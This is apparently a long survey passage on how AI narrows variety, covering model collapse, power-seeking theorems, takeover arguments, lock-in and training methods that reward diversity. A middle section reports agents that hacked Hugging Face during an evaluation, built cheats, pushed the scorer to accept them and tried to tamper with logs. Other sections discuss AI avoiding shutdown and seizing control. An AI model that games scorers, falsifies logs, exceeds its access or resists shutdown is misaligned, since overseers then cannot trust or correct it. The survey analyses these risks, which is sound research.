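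Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from games played between 1950 and 2021. After programs appeared that could beat any human, players made better decisions and more often played moves that departed from earlier games. The programs had shown that moves people had long dismissed could be strong. However, if every professional learns the same new opening from the same program, play becomes more novel but also more uniform.

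### The range of information people receive

A person who asks a chatbot about the Berlin Wall instead of searching the web may see fewer of the available facts and interpretations. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured this for 27 models and 155 topics, many of them historical events and public figures from 12 countries. They gave every model 200 differently worded requests about each topic and split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims. They grouped the claims that meant the same thing and calculated the effective number of different claims.

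The baseline was up to 40 pages from a Google search for each topic. These contained an effective number of 3,110 claims on average, compared with 2,621 for the most varied model, GPT-5. The search figure is 18.7 per cent higher, and the true gap is probably larger, because the pages covered a smaller share of what the web contains on a topic than GPT-5's responses covered of what it could produce.

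More encouragingly, newer versions generally produced more varied claims than older ones in every family of models except Qwen, and Wright and colleagues call the overall increase substantial. This is consistent with the finding that post-training reduces variety, because a new model can lose much of its variety in post-training and still produce more varied claims than its predecessor.

Giving a model relevant passages from web pages before it answered raised the effective number by about 660, from an average of about 940. Larger models produced less varied claims than smaller ones. Wright and colleagues suggest that larger models memorise more and so give the same answer more consistently.

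The measure counts both true and false claims, so a model that invents facts could score well. It also pools 200 answers, far more than anyone reads. An ordinary user is more likely to see the claims that appear in nearly every answer, and those were broad, common facts.

Wright and colleagues compared the models' claims about eight countries with Wikipedia. For five countries, the claims reflected the English version more than the local-language version, and for none was the reverse true to a statistically significant degree. The researchers asked their questions in English, so the result might differ for questions in Hindi or Portuguese.

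### Narrower topics in science

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao and colleagues, 2024) reports that scientists who use AI tools publish, on average, about three times as many papers as those who don't, and receive nearly five times as many citations. But the research that used AI covered a narrower range of topics, by about 5 per cent according to the version published in *Nature*.

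By its own account, the study can't fully identify cause and effect. Productive scientists may be quicker to adopt new tools, which would explain part of the difference in papers and citations. AI is also most useful in fields with plenty of data, so scientists who want to use it may move to those fields and leave questions that would first require collecting data.

If so, sharing a tool is only part of the explanation. Universities reward publications and citations, which are proxies for useful knowledge, and AI makes it easier to increase both by working on popular, data-rich problems. The same tools might broaden science if funders also paid for new measurements. Hao and colleagues call for AI systems that help scientists observe and experiment, not only analyse existing data. They also point out that overlapping work makes results easier to replicate and build on.

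### Training models on the output of other models

Language models write a growing share of the web pages that give search its advantage. Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* (2026) cites an estimate by the company Graphite that AI generated around half of all article-style web pages. Developers train new models on text from the web, so each generation may learn partly from the output of earlier ones.

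Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that repeating this process can cause "model collapse", in which rare cases disappear first and the output eventually bears little resemblance to the original data. Science News' *Here's why turning to AI to train future AIs may be a bad idea* describes one of their tests, in which a prompt about 14th-century architecture eventually produced a list of types of jackrabbit.

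Rare cases can disappear from a model's output by chance alone. Suppose a program learns what a library lends from a sample of 100 loans, then generates 100 imaginary loans to train its successor. If parish histories make up 1 per cent of loans, there is a 37 per cent chance that the sample contains none. The successor then gives them a probability of zero, and so does every later version trained in the same way. Common genres also gain and lose share by chance, but they rarely vanish in one step.

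Let $D$ be the probability that two random loans belong to different genres. With $n$ loans per generation, its expected value after $t$ generations is

$$\mathbb{E}[D_t]=D_0\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^t$$

With 100 loans per generation, about 37 per cent of the original variety is left after 100 generations. Variety falls because each sample is finite and the next model is trained only on that sample, so the loss occurs even though the calculation includes no score or proxy.

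Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that the result depends on throwing away the earlier data. If developers keep the original data and add each generation's output to it, random errors have less effect because the new output is a smaller share of the total. In the library example, adding 100 generated loans to the existing data each time would reduce $D$ by only about 0.6 per cent in total, however many generations followed. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a similar result for a simple statistical model, in which the error grows steadily if new data replaces old but stays below a fixed limit if the data accumulates. They found the same contrast in experiments with language models and other generative models.

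Keeping the original data prevents runaway collapse, but generated text can still harm a model. In 2024, Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues found that even a small constant share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This result and Gerstgrasser and colleagues' can both be true, because Dohmatob's group tested whether more data still helps, while Gerstgrasser's tested whether errors keep growing from one generation to the next.

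Having several different models may also help, as *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) argues. But the choice of data still matters. Wright and colleagues recommend limiting generated text in the databases that chatbots search, because those databases can add variety only if they contain claims the models wouldn't have produced themselves.

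## Seeking control, and futures that cannot be reversed

Developers who keep their original data can train on it again, just as seed companies could go back to other corn after the blight. A loss of variety is much harder to repair when people no longer control the system that caused it. Some researchers argue that capable AI systems would tend to take that control from people, almost whatever their objectives were.

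Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different goals often call for the same means, such as money or staying in operation. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of this for simple environments.

### Why most goals favour keeping options open

In a slightly simplified version of Turner and colleagues' main example, a robot stands in a hallway. It can enter the left room, enter the right room or switch itself off, and it can't undo any of these choices. The right room has two spots, and the robot can stay at either indefinitely. The left room also has two, but the robot can stay at only one of them and must step back from the other. If it switches off, it remains in a single state for ever.

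At each step, the robot receives the reward of the state it is in. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule that fixes the robot's action in each state, and an optimal policy maximises the robot's average reward over a very long time.

| Choice | Power | Chance that this choice is optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off | 0.50 | 24% |
| Left room | 0.58 | 29% |
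| Right room | 0.67 | 47% |

Power here means the reward that the robot can expect if it acts optimally after making the choice. A single random number averages 0.5, and the better of two averages 0.67. The left room falls in between because the robot can spend at most half its time at the second spot. For a state $s$, the general definition is

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

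where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones, $V^*_R$ is the largest total reward the agent can collect, and the average runs over possible reward functions $R$. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which it can't influence.

The ranking of the rooms doesn't depend on the rewards being evenly spread between 0 and 1. If an assignment of rewards makes the left room strictly better, swapping the two rooms' rewards, spot for spot, makes the right room strictly better, because the robot can do everything there that it could do in the left room, and more. Every assignment that favours the left room therefore has a partner that favours the right one. "Most" in the theorem means that, among all the ways of rearranging a given set of rewards over the states, at least as many favour the action with more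 options as favour the other.

Turner and colleagues also prove that agents maximising their long-run average reward tend to end up in larger sets of states where they can remain. Shutdown is usually a single state with no exit, so avoiding it is optimal for most reward functions. In the library, the robot stays on for 76 per cent of random reward functions.

An optimal agent doesn't always take the route with the most options. In another example, a longer route leads to three end points and a more direct one to only two of them. The longer route has more power, 0.75 against 0.67, but the direct route is optimal two times out of three.

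### When one agent's options cost other people theirs

An agent that keeps its options open can be harmless. Turner and colleagues expect optimal policies to avoid breaking a vase straight away, because breaking it leaves fewer possible states. Keeping options open becomes a problem when several agents need the same resources or authority.

Suppose two librarians each manage five of a building's ten rooms and can fill each room with either books or computers. Each librarian can create 32 different arrangements. If one takes over three of the other's rooms, that librarian can create 256 arrangements and the other only four. The building still has 1,024 possible arrangements, but one librarian now controls eight of the ten rooms. If that librarian maximises loans, they will probably fill all eight with thrillers. An agent can therefore widen its own options and then use them to narrow the range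 of outcomes for everyone.

An agent can also gain options without taking any from others, as a librarian does by learning to repair computers. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense, and they write that they don't yet understand formally when this would disempower others. Gallow is more doubtful. He argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that if power means the ability to pursue one's own ends, what counts as power depends on those ends, so a machine could gain power without humanity losing any.

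### What a count of possible goals can predict

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent with random desires. Every outcome has the same expected value to the agent, and learning how much it values one outcome reveals nothing about how much it values the others. When such an agent makes a single decision between two acts, it is equally likely to prefer either one, even if one is to seize power.

When an agent chooses among three or more acts, it has a small bias towards those that leave less to chance. Suppose one act has a certain result and two others are coin tosses, each between two results of its own. If the desires follow a normal distribution, the agent chooses the certain act about 37 per cent of the time and each coin toss about 32 per cent. An act has to be unusually good to beat two others, and a coin toss is less likely to be because its value is the average of two random numbers,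 which is less often extremely high or low.

Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping one's present desires and another towards acts that allow more choices later. The second fits the two-room result, where the robot chooses again after it enters a room. But Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources. If an agent's only goal is to deliver a carton of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources first would delay the delivery.

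Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts the theorem but rejects what people infer from it. An agent with power in Turner and colleagues' sense is well placed to achieve its goals, and those goals might be to save whales or benefit humanity. An argument for catastrophe has to show that many agents would pursue power so far that they permanently disempower people.

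He also shows how much the count depends on how one draws the graph. In his "Dreamland" example, the shutdown state becomes a network of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can move between but never leave. If ten of these replace the library robot's single shutdown state, entering them is optimal for 76 per cent of random rewards, up from 24 per cent. Taken at face value, the count implies that developers could keep most agents harmless by offering them Dreamland. One could reply that a sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally. But then we can infer little about what the agent will choose from the number of states, which the argument for shutdown avoidance relied on.

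Thorstad's most damaging objection is that the number of reward functions that favour avoiding shutdown is little evidence of which goals a developer's training will produce. Similarly, a person who could help an old woman across the road could also rob, blackmail or murder her. Each additional crime adds ways of rearranging the person's values so that some crime ranks highest, but it doesn't make the person more likely to commit one. Turner and colleagues count every rearrangement of a reward function equally, but they partly concede the objection by acknowledging that some rearrangements are more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward.

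*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) adds that theorems of this kind assume an agent that maximises a discounted sum of the rewards it receives at each time step, and make substantial assumptions about the decisions it faces. The paper still finds an "important kernel of truth" in the idea and tries to state it more generally.

### Agents that aren't optimal

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the original theorem's assumption of optimality. That assumption left the theorem open to the objection that it is irrelevant to real AI, since no trained system of any complexity is optimal.

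They use the example of Pac-Man, a video game in which the player eats fruit and avoids ghosts. Suppose a game can end in death, a cherry or an apple, and a program assigns these the values 10, 5 and 0 in some order. There are six possible orders. A program that maximises value survives in the four where a fruit has the highest value and dies in the two where death does.

The same counting argument applies to any decision procedure that is retargetable, meaning that somebody can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another by rearranging its settings. If each setting that leads to death has $n$ rearrangements that lead to survival, and no two of these settings share a rearrangement, then at least $n$ times as many settings lead to survival as to death. This holds even if the procedure learns by trial and error or picks its end states at random. It doesn't hold for a program that always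 chooses death, whatever its settings, because that program isn't retargetable.

Turner and Tadepalli expect better learning algorithms to be more retargetable. In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the early algorithm DQN couldn't learn to leave the first room, so no change to the reward for collecting items could send it elsewhere. Go-Explore, a later algorithm, explores well enough that the reward affects where it ends up. On this view, present systems might seem to have no tendency to seek power simply because they can't yet carry out the plans it would require.

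The generalisation answers the objection about optimality but not Thorstad's objection about counting, because the theorem still gives every rearranged setting equal weight. The link to a trained system's own goals is also speculative, since Turner and Tadepalli suggest but don't prove that training with different rewards would give an agent different internal goals. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), applies the prediction only insofar as trained policies optimise the reward that developers used to train them.

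### The argument for a single-goal catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a machine far more capable than people could be catastrophic almost regardless of its goal. Even a machine built only to calculate digits of pi would often have reason to acquire unlimited resources and remove potential threats, and people might be both threats and raw material. Yudkowsky considers human extinction the most likely result of building superhuman AI under anything like present conditions. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a system that must cure cancer as quickly as possible, and within weeks gives every living person several tumours to test treatments faster.

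In these scenarios, the system holds the world in whatever state suits its goal. Qualities that the goal leaves out fall to their minimum, as they do in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, and nobody is left who can switch the system off.

Ordinary proxy failure requires only an objective that leaves something out and an optimiser that trades it away. The catastrophe depends on several further premises:

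- The system pursues lasting goals in the world, and doesn't merely produce the kinds of output that scored well in training.
- It cares so much about its goal, or so little about people, that it would accept their disempowerment as a price. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that a state which seeks power doesn't necessarily destroy all its rivals, since it may also give some weight to the welfare of people abroad.
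- Taking control is worth the cost and the risk of failure. As Gallow notes, a billion dollars would help most of us achieve our ends, but few of us try to become billionaires.
- The system has the ability and the access to take control, while developers, governments and rival AI systems all fail to stop it.
- It keeps both its control and its goal. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, which conflicts with Gallow's finding of a bias towards doing so.

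The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out a similar chain in six steps and, in 2021, gave each step a probability, assuming the earlier ones held. Multiplied together, these probabilities implied a risk of about 5 per cent by 2070, and he later raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. This calculation covers only one route. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, stress that evidence for one step doesn't support the whole chain, and that blocking one route leaves others open, including deliberate misuse and careless deployment by competing organisations.

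Thorstad thinks the premise about extreme goals has the least support. Russell's scenario would make sense for a machine that took a short instruction literally, but language models understand a good deal about what people mean. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everybody with tumours to speed up its research, it answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence against crude misunderstanding, but weaker evidence about conduct, because a model that answers a question correctly may still act differently during a long, scored task.

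An incident in July 2026 shows that AI agents can break rules on a large scale in pursuit of a score. While OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, an evaluation of hacking ability, they coordinated a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the findings of a six-day investigation at OpenAI's premises for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Greenblatt's summary of the same title (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate environments used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they had a method of cheating that worked across the whole evaluation, and they then spent days trying to make the scorer accept their cheats, partly by attempting to tamper with logs. They exchanged more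 than 70,000 messages, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). One investigator, in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the incident a major warning shot. The incident is good evidence that agents can gain unauthorised access when it might raise a score. But their efforts centred on one evaluation and lasted days, so the incident doesn't show that they had goals beyond it, wanted lasting control over people or could have kept such control against opposition.

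### Losing influence gradually

People could also lose control without any AI system trying to take it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that firms serve people partly because they need workers and customers, and states partly because they need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI can do the work more cheaply, a firm that maximises profit and a state that maximises revenue or security will both need people less.

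Suppose a city raises 80 per cent of its revenue from taxes on wages and 20 per cent from taxes on companies. A general strike would threaten most of its budget, so the council has a strong reason to listen to workers. If automation reduces the share from wages to 10 per cent, a strike would threaten much less of the budget. The council may still listen to workers because its members need votes or care about residents, but it has lost one practical reason.

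Kulveit and colleagues expect that as people lose influence in one area, they will lose it faster in others. At present, voters can restrain firms through regulation, and workers who dislike a government can fund its opponents. In a largely automated economy, firms could spend more on lobbying while workers had less money to oppose them, and AI systems might also produce much of the news and culture that shapes how people vote. Each decision to automate could look reasonable to the manager or minister who made it, even though it reduced people's influence, which neither profit nor revenue measures.

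Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the July incident, questioned this argument in an online discussion in 2025. He doubted that such a failure was plausible if developers could make individual AI systems follow their designers' intentions without much extra cost. People could then ask their own systems to warn them if they were losing influence and help them keep it. His reply is strong for people who have such systems and enough money or authority to act on the advice. It is weaker if caution is a competitive disadvantage, for example if a country that keeps human officers in charge of its defences becomes easier to defeat.

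Another objection is that people often keep their rights after their labour stops mattering. Pensioners can't threaten to strike, yet they vote, own property and receive public money. But they live among workers who expect to grow old, and their property depends on courts and police forces that people still run.

Countries that depend on oil revenue offer a rough historical test, since their governments can raise money without taxing many workers. Researchers disagree about the results. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found in 2011 that, over the long run, dependence on oil and minerals didn't generally make countries more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that oil did hinder democracy after the 1970s, when governments took a larger share of the profits. Even a clear result would be an imperfect guide, because oil states still need people to staff their armies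 and government offices.

People can delegate a great deal to machines without losing control for good. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish the transfer of authority from the erosion of human influence, and both from the loss of any realistic way to restore that influence. A government that hands its tax system to an AI can take the system back if it still has officials who understand taxes, a replacement system and the legal power to make the change. If it dismisses the officials and lets the alternatives disappear, the arrangement becomes harder to reverse, even though nobody has forbidden it.

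### Lock-in

Lock-in occurs when some feature of the world becomes very hard to reverse. Political regimes have rarely achieved it for long, because leaders die, their successors disagree with them, officials gradually reinterpret the rules, and outsiders invade. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman ask whether AI that matched people at all relevant mental work could remove these causes of change.

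A digital system doesn't age, and its owner can copy it exactly. Error correction can also protect a record of its goals. Suppose an institution stores five copies of its constitution, and each copy has a 1 per cent chance per year of an error in a particular word. If the institution compares the copies every year and restores the majority version, an error survives only if at least three copies contain the same wrong word. The chance of that in any year is at most about 1 in 100,000. With nine copies, it is at most about 1 in 80 million. Words can still be ambiguous, so Finnveden and colleagues suggest also storing AI systems that understand the original meaning, and restarting them when a new question comes up.

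They conclude that such an institution could pursue almost any values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They claim only that this is technically feasible, not that it is likely. They assume that somebody can build AI that reliably serves the chosen values, and that no outside rival is strong enough to overthrow the institution. People could also use the same methods to protect a constitution that guaranteed many different ways of life. That would close off some futures, but it might leave more open than a contest that a single group eventually won.

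Tianyi Qiu and colleagues study a milder form, the lock-in of beliefs, in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025). Language models learn what people believe, repeat it to them and then learn from what people write next. In the paper's mathematical model, people and an AI revise their beliefs based on one another's beliefs as well as new observations. When they trust each other enough, they can become confident in something false.

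The danger comes from counting the same evidence repeatedly. Suppose 100 people each measure a temperature with a typical error of 20 degrees, so their average has a typical error of 2 degrees. An AI learns the average and reports it back. If people treat the report as 100 new measurements, and this repeats until they have counted the original measurements 16 times, they will think the typical error is only half a degree. New measurements could still correct a mistake, but people would give them too little weight.

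Qiu and colleagues support the model with simulations in which language models play the people, and with logs of real conversations with versions of GPT. In the logs, the variety of ideas in users' messages dropped suddenly after the release of new versions, and the drop persisted. A feedback loop could explain this, but so could new versions attracting different users or tasks, since nobody assigned people to versions at random. What people wrote to a chatbot also may not reflect how firmly they held their beliefs. Researchers could test for lock-in more directly by giving regular users and non-users the same evidence against a belief they share, and checking whether the regular users are slower to change their minds.

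## Objectives and selection rules that reward diversity

Preventing a range of outcomes from narrowing is usually easier than widening it again after lock-in. A system optimised for its average score is not rewarded for keeping a second good answer once it has found one. Engineers who want variety therefore have to reward it in the objective or protect it in the rule that decides which results to keep.

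### Novelty search

The most radical method, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley's novelty search, drops the objective and rewards a program only for behaving differently from earlier programs. It suits problems where the obvious score is misleading. For example, a robot in a maze might earn points for stopping close to the exit, when a dead end finishes just short of it. A search that maximises points will favour programs that send the robot into the dead end, because the route to the exit leads away from it at first.

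The designer has to choose a description of behaviour and a way to measure the distance between two descriptions. For the maze, Lehman and Stanley used the spot where each robot stopped. A robot's novelty is its average distance from its $k$ nearest neighbours:

$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} d(x,\mu_i)$$

The neighbours $\mu_i$ come from the current population and from an archive of past behaviours. If a robot's three nearest neighbours stopped 2, 3 and 4 metres from where it stopped, its novelty is 3. The search adds sufficiently novel behaviours to the archive, breeds the next generation from the most novel robots with small random changes, and repeats. Once many robots have stopped in the dead end, another robot that stops there has a novelty near zero.

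Novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs at producing a robot that reached the exit of a maze with misleading dead ends. The same learning algorithm succeeded in 3 of 40 runs when it rewarded closeness to the exit, and in 4 of 40 when it chose at random which robots to breed.

Lehman and Stanley then removed two of the outer walls. Robots could now be rewarded for novelty just by wandering the empty ground outside, and novelty search solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs. Rewarding closeness to the goal did no better, solving it in 2 of 100. Novelty search had worked in the closed maze partly because the walls left robots few new things to do except find the way through.

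### MAP-Elites

Novelty search has no interest in whether a behaviour is any good. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe a method that looks for the best solution of each kind. A library could use it to design purchasing plans:

1. Choose a performance measure, such as loans per year, and a few features, such as the share of histories and the average age of the books. Divide each feature into bands, so that the bands form a grid of cells.
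2. Generate some plans at random and put each in the cell that matches its features. If two plans belong in the same cell, keep the one with more loans.
3. Pick a filled cell at random, copy its plan and make a random change.
4. Measure the new plan's features and performance.
5. If its cell is empty, or holds a plan with fewer loans, put the new plan there. Otherwise discard it.
6. Return to step 3 until the time or money runs out.

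A history-heavy plan with 400 loans can replace a similar plan with 350, but it never competes with a thriller plan that has 900.

Mouret and Clune contrast using a grid with adding a bonus to the objective. Earlier searches for soft robots that could move had rarely used a stiff, bone-like material. A bonus for bone might have produced robots with too much of it, and nobody knew in advance how much bone to reward. A grid with the amount of bone as one feature gives the best robot found for each amount.

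Mouret and Clune compared MAP-Elites with a conventional evolutionary search, a version of novelty search and random sampling on a task in which small neural networks had to recognise patterns. MAP-Elites filled more cells of the grid and found better solutions in them. It also found the best single solution, even though the conventional search optimised only for that. Good solutions often had ancestors in distant parts of the grid, so a weak solution of one kind could lead to a strong solution of another. Mouret and Clune called these data preliminary and planned to redo the experiments.

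The method takes a lot of resources because it has to test a great many candidates, as Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) acknowledge in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*. It also creates variety only in the features somebody chose. If the library's grid has no feature for language, every plan in it might contain only books in English.

### Changing the target of training

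A language model produces every kind of answer from a single set of probabilities, with no grid that reserves a place for each kind. Researchers therefore try to change the probabilities that training aims for.

The recommendation program starts with 60 per cent thrillers, 30 per cent romances and 10 per cent histories. The table shows the target under five rules, first when all three genres score 1 and then when histories score 0.9.

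| Rule | All score 1 | Histories score 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise the average score | any mixture | any mixture without histories |
| Add a KL penalty, β = 0.02 | 60 / 30 / 10 | 66.6 / 33.3 / 0.1 |
| Add an entropy bonus, β = 0.02 | 33 / 33 / 33 | 49.8 / 49.8 / 0.3 |
| Match probability to score | 33 / 33 / 33 | 34.5 / 34.5 / 31.0 |
| Rescale the rewards, cutoff 0.8 | 33 / 33 / 33 | 33 / 33 / 33 |

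An entropy bonus adds $\beta H$ to the objective, where $H$ is the entropy of the program's choices. It removes the base model's preference for thrillers, but small differences in score still have exponential effects, as GX-Chen and colleagues point out.

The bonus has a worse problem with whole texts, because it also rewards nonsense. A vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces allows about $10^{94}$ different strings of 20 pieces. Suppose one string scores 1 and all the others score 0. For the good string to get half the probability at the exact optimum, $\beta$ must be as low as 0.0046. At that value, a second string scoring 0.9 would be about 2.5 billion times less likely than the good one. Raising $\beta$ makes the output mostly gibberish, and lowering it concentrates the output even more.

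GX-Chen and colleagues keep the KL penalty and change the rewards. Under the penalty, two answers are equally likely in the target when

$$R(y_2)-R(y_1)=\beta\ln\frac{p_0(y_1)}{p_0(y_2)}$$

Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, starts from a good answer that the base model often produces and raises the rewards of rarer good answers until this condition holds. With $\beta=0.02$, romances need an extra 0.014 and histories an extra 0.036. Answers below the cutoff keep their original scores. GX-Chen and colleagues report more diversity with no loss of quality in language models and in a model that designs molecules.

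Differences in quality above the cutoff have no effect, so in the table a history that scores 0.9 becomes as likely as a thriller that scores 1. The method also gives equal probability to each answer rather than each idea, so if nine good answers recommend thrillers and one recommends a history, thrillers still get 90 per cent of the target probability.

### Matching probability to score

Under the fourth rule, an answer with twice the score is twice as likely. Generative flow networks, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues developed, do this by treating probability like water flowing through partly built answers. The flow into each partial answer must equal the flow out of it, and the flow into a finished answer must equal its score.

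Sinha and colleagues reach the same target with a smaller change, which they call inverse probability scaling. They divide each answer's score by the share of the current batch that gave the same answer. Suppose ten recommendations contain six thrillers, three romances and one history, and each scores 1. A thriller now earns 1/0.6, or 1.67, a romance earns 3.33 and the history earns 10. Each genre earns 10 in total, so thrillers no longer get extra practice for being common. In their simplified model, the adjustable number for option $i$ changes at the rate

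$$\frac{dz_i}{dt}=r_i-p_i\sum_k r_k$$

For thrillers, this is $1-0.6\times3=-0.8$. For romances it is 0.1 and for histories 0.7. The changes stop when each genre has a third.

They tested the method on puzzles with many valid answers and measured the share of those answers that a trained model produced. Replacing the ordinary algorithm, GRPO, with the new method raised the share from 16 to 44 per cent on puzzles about cause and effect, from 32 to 90 per cent on puzzles about reconstructing three-dimensional shapes, and from 10 to 61 per cent on puzzles about genetic interactions. FlowRL, a method based on flow networks, did about as badly as GRPO on all three.

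The gains depend on settings such as batch size. The program estimates how common each answer is from a small batch. With batches of four, it produced only 18 per cent of the answers to the cause-and-effect puzzles, and with larger batches it produced between 26 and 44 per cent, without a clear trend. The estimate also requires answers that repeat exactly. Essays almost never do, so someone would first have to decide which essays count as the same.

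Making each answer's probability proportional to its score also gives bad answers some probability. If three good answers score 1 and 300 poor ones score 0.01, the poor answers together get half the probability. Adding 1 to every score would not change which answers ordinary maximisation selects, but here it would reduce the good answers' combined share from 50 per cent to about 2 per cent.

d'Aliberti and colleagues avoid changing the reward. Their method, Re:Max, stores the first correct example of each solution that the model finds to a training problem. It then trains on the stored examples equally often, so a solution the model found once gets as much extra practice as one it found a hundred times. On ModeBench, adding this practice improved both accuracy and variety among correct answers, for models of three sizes. But it can preserve only solutions the model has already found, and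 it needs a program that can tell them apart.

### Rewarding a set of answers

No program can check the answers to open-ended requests, so developers compare several answers to the same prompt and reward each one for differing from the rest. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) introduces a method called DARLING, which multiplies a quality score by a diversity score. An excellent answer with a quality of 0.9 and a diversity of 0.2 gets a reward of 0.18, while a decent but more unusual one with a quality of 0.6 and a diversity of 0.5 gets 0.30. An answer with zero quality gets no reward, even if it is very different from the others. In the paper's tests, DARLING's answers had the highest quality and the most variety in wording and meaning of all the methods compared.

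In a later comparison, *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) retrained the model Qwen3-8B with DARLING and found that greater diversity sometimes came with lower accuracy. With DARLING's own choice of training data, the average distance between answers rose from 0.16 to 0.23, and accuracy on seven general tests hardly changed. With a different mixture of data, the distance rose to 0.31, but accuracy fell from 62.9 to 57.9 per cent, and accuracy on school mathematics fell from 84.5 to 63.5 per cent. The comparison comes from researchers with a rival method and uses a different model, so it doesn't refute the original result.

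The rival method, MoDA, gives the model a numbered role, such as "You are role 3", before each request. Six roles answer the same prompt. An answer earns a diversity reward equal to half its cosine distance from the nearest of the other five, provided that its quality passes a threshold:

$$\tau=s_{\min}+\alpha\,(s_{\max}-\bar s)$$

Here $s_{\min}$, $\bar s$ and $s_{\max}$ are the lowest, average and highest quality scores of five answers from the untrained model. If those scores are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, an answer must score at least 3. Five identical answers earn no reward, even if a sixth is different, because each answer is compared only with its nearest neighbour.

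On open-ended questions, MoDA raised the average distance from 0.13 to 0.48 and the Vendi score from 1.8 to 4.4. The paper also reports that accuracy on the general tests rose by ten points, but this gain shrank to one point when the model could reason before answering. In another test, an untrained Llama model scored 16 per cent on four-option questions, where guessing would give about 25 per cent. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning to answer in the expected format.

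With reasoning switched on, the average distance between answers on one creative benchmark rose from 0.26 to 0.80, but quality fell from 4.9 to 3.4. On the open-ended questions, for which the paper gives no quality scores, the distance reached 0.91, so two answers to the same question had an average similarity of only 0.09. In *Artificial Hivemind*, answers to unrelated questions had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2. The two papers used different embeddings, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but such a large distance suggests that some answers may have strayed from the question.

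### Separating the choice of subject from the writing

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* that fine-tuning teaches a model both how to write a good answer, which developers want, and to choose from the narrow range of subjects in the fine-tuning examples, which they may not want.

Springer and colleagues put a short description before every document in the original training data, giving its topic, its field and the people in it. During fine-tuning, the model sees descriptions of the example answers but isn't trained to predict them. When asked for a story, the model first writes a description, drawing on the broad range it learned from the original data, and then writes a story to match.

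By their measure, this reduced the loss of diversity to about a sixth of the loss under ordinary fine-tuning. On stories, a model with 2.5 billion parameters closed roughly 85 per cent of the gap between the fine-tuned and base models. The main drawback is that developers have to prepare for it before they train the base model, so they can't add it to an existing model. It also keeps any imbalances in the original data. If most stories on the web take place in a few rich countries, most of the model's stories will too.

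### Asking for several answers at once

Users can't retrain a commercial model, but they can change the prompt. In 2025, Jiayi Zhang and colleagues proposed verbalized sampling, in which a user asks the model for several answers and the probability of each. For example, a user might ask for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of one joke. Zhang and colleagues reported that this made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as ordinary prompting did.

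Their explanation starts with the people who rate answers during post-training. Raters tend to prefer familiar text, even when two answers are equally good. Suppose this preference adds $\alpha\ln p_0(y)$ to the score of each answer. The optimum under a KL penalty then becomes

$$p^*(y)\propto p_0(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, training squares the base model's probabilities and rescales them to sum to one, so three equally good genres with shares of 60, 30 and 10 per cent end up with about 78, 20 and 2 per cent. When a prompt asks for one joke, a preference for typical text favours the most familiar joke. The preference does less harm when the prompt asks for five jokes with their probabilities, because a typical reply to that request is a varied list.

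Springer and colleagues tested a similar prompt that asked for many stories at once but not for probabilities. It increased variety more than their other prompts did, but the models' stories were still less varied than those of their base models. The probabilities a model writes down may not match how often it would give each answer, so they aren't a reliable measure of what is common.

### Ranked lists

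A recommender also chooses a set of items, and scoring each item separately can fill the list with very similar ones. Suppose 60 per cent of a reader's loans are thrillers and 40 per cent are histories, so the library's program gives each thriller a score of 0.6 and each history 0.4. If the page has room for two books, the program will always show two thrillers.

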